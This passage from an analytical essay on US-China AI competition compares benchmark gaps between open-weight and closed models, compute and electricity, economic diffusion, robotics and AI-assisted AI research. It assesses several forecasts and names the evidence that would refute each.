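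| Early December | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

Some of this movement comes from the tests. The gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 grew from 3 points in July to 6 in September because Artificial Analysis changed its index in between. The rest comes from releases. Between early September and late October, one new Kimi model cut the gap on the old tests from 9 points to 3. In the next five weeks, Anthropic's new model widened the gap from 12 points to 18. A forecast for a single day therefore depends heavily on who released a model last.

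The falling line also combined two trends. On coding tests, open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most of the other tests the lag had grown somewhat. For example, coding might make up a third of an index, with its lag falling from 15 months to 1.5 while the lag on everything else grows from five months to six. The average lag would then fall from 8.3 months to 4.5, and a straight line through those two points would soon reach zero. But coding could take at most another half a month off the average, which would then rise if the lag on the other tests kept growing.

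Short series make this worse. Raschka's lags at release were 130 days for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a line fitted to those three reaches zero in about 2029. Adding Llama 3.1, an American model from July 2024 with a lag of 71 days, moves that date past 2035. Another comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found the gap was smallest when R1 came out, although R1 has the longest lag of these four on Raschka's scale.

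Test results published that same week could support either conclusion. Amazon (2026), introducing its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on the programming test DeepSWE, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 71.2. Someone who looked only at those scores could have concluded that the trend line was right. But on Amazon's own tasks, which it had kept out of training, Kimi scored 58.6 and the two closed models scored 85.3 and 80.8. Amazon chose those tasks, and its own model came first among the open-weight models.

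Some news coverage was out of date. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on 4 December. That gap was correct in October, but the leader had gained seven points since then.

### Compute: a lead of months or of years?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from 14 May, sets out two scenarios for the competition between the United States and China. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of AI. It accepts that talent, data and better methods matter, but argues that each is "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". Developers discover better methods by running experiments, and experiments use chips, so Anthropic expects a lead in compute to become a lead in methods.

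In the first scenario, Washington stops chip smuggling, the renting of chips abroad and the distillation of American models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the second, it does not stop them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

Unlike most of the older forecasts, Anthropic's has a measure and a date, and it concerns an input that is scarce. But Anthropic has a stake, since it competes with the companies it wants the US government to restrict. It also gives little weight to how far shared methods can make up for missing chips.

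Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter rules would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. Under the lag formula used earlier, that gap would mean a lag of 18 to 21 months if those methods never spread between the countries, well within Anthropic's range. If methods improve threefold a year and spread at once, the lag would be about 11 months, just below the range. For today's gap, the calculation with instant spread gives nine months, but most tests find four to seven. Chips alone therefore probably won't produce a 12-month lead. American developers would also have to keep their methods secret and stop rivals from training on their models' outputs.

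The range also implies a sharp slowdown in China. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have been four months behind on average this year. A lag of 12 months by December 2028 would mean that Chinese developers made only 16 months' worth of progress in the next two years, and a lag of 24 months would mean that they made only four months' worth.

The forecast is hard to refute because, if the lag is still short in 2028, Anthropic can say that Washington failed to act. But the November 2026 rule on rented chips is one of the measures Anthropic asked for. If the government enforces that rule and also curbs smuggling and distillation, a Chinese model that matches a 2028 American frontier model within nine months would count against the forecast. The latest date for such a match is September 2029.

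The release of GLM-5.5, the Chinese developer Zhipu's next large model, could give an earlier sign of the new rule's effect. In late November EconoTimes reported that the limits on compute could delay the model from November into 2027. If it appears by June 2027 and is no more than four months behind the frontier, the rule will have had little effect in its first half-year.

In *The Compute Coalition*, a June 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy also argue that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead.

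The AI Futures Project made a different forecast in a 2025 essay defending its scenario of the next few years. It expected China to trail the United States by three to six months through 2028. It assumed that the United States would keep about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. From 2026, China would begin to pool most of its share in a single national project with 10% of the world's compute, while the largest American project would have 15% to 20%. The American project would then have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, which the lag formula converts to a lead of three to five months.

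China's lag matches the AI Futures Project's forecast, but there is no sign that the country is pooling its AI chips, as the forecast also expected. China's entire share of AI compute is now about 10%, so a national project on the forecast scale would need almost every AI chip in the country. The strongest Chinese models of late 2026 came from separate companies, such as Moonshot and Zhipu. If China has no national project by the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project will have been right about the lag but wrong about its cause. An average lag outside three to six months in 2028 would count against the forecast of its length.

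The AI Futures Project also expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if it becomes strict. The project thinks China will be in a strong position if AI's most rapid progress comes in the 2030s instead of 2027 and 2028.

### China's spare electricity

Data centres need power, and China has been building power stations much faster than the United States. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States. Goldman Sachs projected that by 2030 China would have about 400 gigawatts to spare, more than three times what all the world's data centres would need. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", citing cheaper energy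 and lighter regulation. He softened this within hours. Both companies had an interest in making these claims, since Nvidia wanted permission to sell more chips to China and OpenAI wanted more power stations built in the United States.

Treating spare electricity as China's advantage in AI looks like the old mistake of counting what is plentiful, since China is short of chips, not power. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so China's roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, counting smuggled ones, would need about 2.4 gigawatts. In 2024 China added that much generating capacity about every two days, although much of it was solar and wind, which don't run all the time. The 400 spare gigawatts could power nearly 300 million H100s, about 14 times the number of H100-equivalents bought worldwide by the end of 2025.

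Cheap power helps a little because it makes Huawei's less efficient chips cheaper to run, but it doesn't increase the number of chips Huawei can make.

Electricity could become scarce in the United States, however. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that his company had chips in stock that it could not plug in. American data centres held about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, which would need some 20 gigawatts, or about 4% of the country's average electricity output. If compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and chips become 40% more efficient each year, data centres will need about 110 gigawatts by the end of 2027, more than a fifth of average output. The United States is unlikely to add that much power so quickly, so the growth of compute will probably slow unless more of it moves abroad.

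Electricity may matter more from 2028 than it has so far. The AI Futures Project judged that the United States could find enough power through 2028 but agreed that China would have the advantage later. A lack of power does not yet seem to be holding the United States back, since its share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. If that share is still above 70% in 2028, the forecast that electricity will put China ahead will have failed for this decade.

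### Who will use AI most widely?

Other forecasters think the best models matter less than *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into ordinary use across an economy. They disagree about which country this favours.

JPMorganChase describes the US government as focused on the most advanced hardware and models, and the Chinese government as focused on rapid adoption at home, cheap open models that are "good enough", and exports of Chinese technology. JPMorganChase doesn't predict here which strategy will win.

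The Chinese government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 sets targets for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It has the same weakness as the 2017 plan, because officials can meet the targets by counting every phone that comes with an AI assistant.

Jeffrey Ding, who built the 2018 index, expects something quite different. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter from about two weeks after Anthropic's paper, he argues that general-purpose technologies, which change many industries at once, take decades to spread. He says his research has confirmed this for more than ten of them. Electricity is the usual example. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories got most of the benefit in the 1920s, after they had rebuilt their production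 lines around electric motors.

He also claims that China has a "diffusion deficit". It has strong cloud-computing companies, but its businesses are only half as likely as American ones to use the cloud. He therefore rejects the idea that China would win on adoption if its models were as good as American ones.

Ding also objects that Anthropic's timetable keeps moving. In January 2025 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and in May 2026 the company expected transformative AI by 2028. The objection is fair, although a forecast that slips by a year or two can still come true. Ding argues that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the drawbacks of export controls matter more, because China has time to build its own chip industry. The AI Futures Project says something similar about the 2030s, and disagrees with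 Ding mainly about when AI will have its large effects.

Both sides cite evidence about how quickly AI spreads. Anthropic writes that Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in the Firefox browser in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Mozilla put the model to use within weeks, but it is one organisation and already knew how to find and fix bugs. Ding cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written work, and their main job became designing the conditions in which AI agents could work. He argues that a whole economy or army will need much longer to make such changes.

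Ding's claim about slow diffusion would be seriously weakened if productivity in the United States or China grew at least one percentage point faster in both 2028 and 2029 than it did on average in the 2010s, with AI the likely cause. A survey that asked businesses in both countries the same question would refute his claim of a diffusion deficit in China if it found by the end of 2028 that as many Chinese firms as American ones used AI in their main work. Counts of chatbot users wouldn't settle the question, because his claim concerns businesses and armies.

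China's bet also has to pay for itself, and Rhodium Group's finding that China's internet giants are short of cash suggests that having many users doesn't guarantee this. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that open models' long-term prospects depend more on economics than on ability. It predicts that companies will use them increasingly for repetitive automated tasks, as measured by their share of the market for paid access to models. It also suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on their users' feedback, which open developers rarely see. The prediction about automated tasks has no date, but it will have proved wrong if open models' share of that market is no higher at the end of 2027 than in mid-2026.

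### Robots

Lee made a new forecast in October 2025, speaking by video at a TED conference on AI in San Francisco. He predicted that within years China would dominate the making of robots and consumer AI applications, while the United States would keep its lead in research and in AI for businesses. He cited China's manufacturing supply chains and Chinese investors' readiness to fund robotics. This forecast is better than his earlier one because it specifies where he expects each country to lead and relies on factories, which are harder to copy than web text.

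Forecasts that China will lead in robotics partly describe the present. China already leads in industrial robots and in humanoid ones, which have arms and legs and can use tools made for people. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, and two Chinese makers, AgiBot and Unitree, supplied more than 9,000 of them. Predicting that a country will extend its lead is safer than predicting that one country will overtake another.

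It is less clear that building the robots is the hardest part. A robot that can do many jobs also needs software that understands instructions and plans movements. Artificial Analysis has begun testing how well language models do this, and in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79, GPT-6.2 Sol 78 and Claude Fable 5.2 75. These American models could already do most of the basic tasks in an early version of the test. If general-purpose software is the harder part, Chinese factories could end up making the cheaper part of the product, as phone makers did when Apple and Google owned the operating systems.

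Lee still invests in Chinese start-ups. He gave no exact date, but five years is a generous reading of "within years". His forecast will have failed in an important way if makers outside China supply more than half of the humanoid robots sold in 2030, or if most Chinese-made robots sold that year depend on American models.

### AI that does AI research

Parrack argues that a country with more chips can run more AI systems as researchers. As AI systems do a larger share of the research, China's lead in human researchers should matter less. The use of AI systems to help build their own successors is usually called *recursive self-improvement*.

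Experts disagree about whether this has begun. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming and could greatly speed up progress. Others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Google DeepMind has published evidence on both sides within two months. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

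*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. AI systems were helping researchers design, train and debug the next ones. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he did not claim the process runs without people, and said humans would keep oversight of it.

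The two statements can both be true. AI may now do a large share of the work while each further improvement gets harder, so progress continues at the old speed but would have slowed without AI. The October finding is the stronger evidence about speed, because it compares the laboratory's results with its own trend. Kavukcuoglu was talking about four Gemini 4 releases between 13 October and 18 November, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. Scores on the Artificial Analysis index did rise in those weeks, from 50 for Argon in October to 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon in November. But the four models balance speed and depth differently, so part of the difference may come from a choice about how much compute each one uses.

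Even if AI research were fully automated, progress would not increase in proportion to the number of chips, because AI researchers need the same chips for their experiments. The AI Futures Project models a case in which AI researchers as good as the best humans increase the pool of research talent a thousandfold, but progress becomes only 25 times faster. The project concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent would barely matter.

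That conclusion goes too far. If the speed of progress rises smoothly with talent, and a thousandfold increase in talent makes progress 25 times faster, then doubling talent makes it about 1.4 times faster and quadrupling talent about 1.9 times faster. The true figures are probably lower, since the modelled AI researchers are also better than the average human. Still, even a 1.4-fold difference in speed, sustained for several years, would produce a bigger gap than the few months that now separate the two countries.

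The country with more chips also might not keep the benefit to itself. Chinese developers can already use American models in their own research, which Anthropic gives as one reason for a narrow gap in its second scenario. They can also run their own strong open-weight models. A lead in automated researchers would last only if developers kept their best models away from rivals, or if the number of copies running mattered much more than their quality.

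Google DeepMind's measurements offer the earliest test of the forecast that AI progress will accelerate. That forecast will look weak if Google DeepMind or another leading developer reports in late 2027 that AI does most of its research but capability is still rising at the old rate. Testing whether the American compute advantage produces a growing lead will take longer. If AI does most of the research at the leading American companies by the end of 2028 and Chinese models are still only about four months behind, the advantage will not have produced one.
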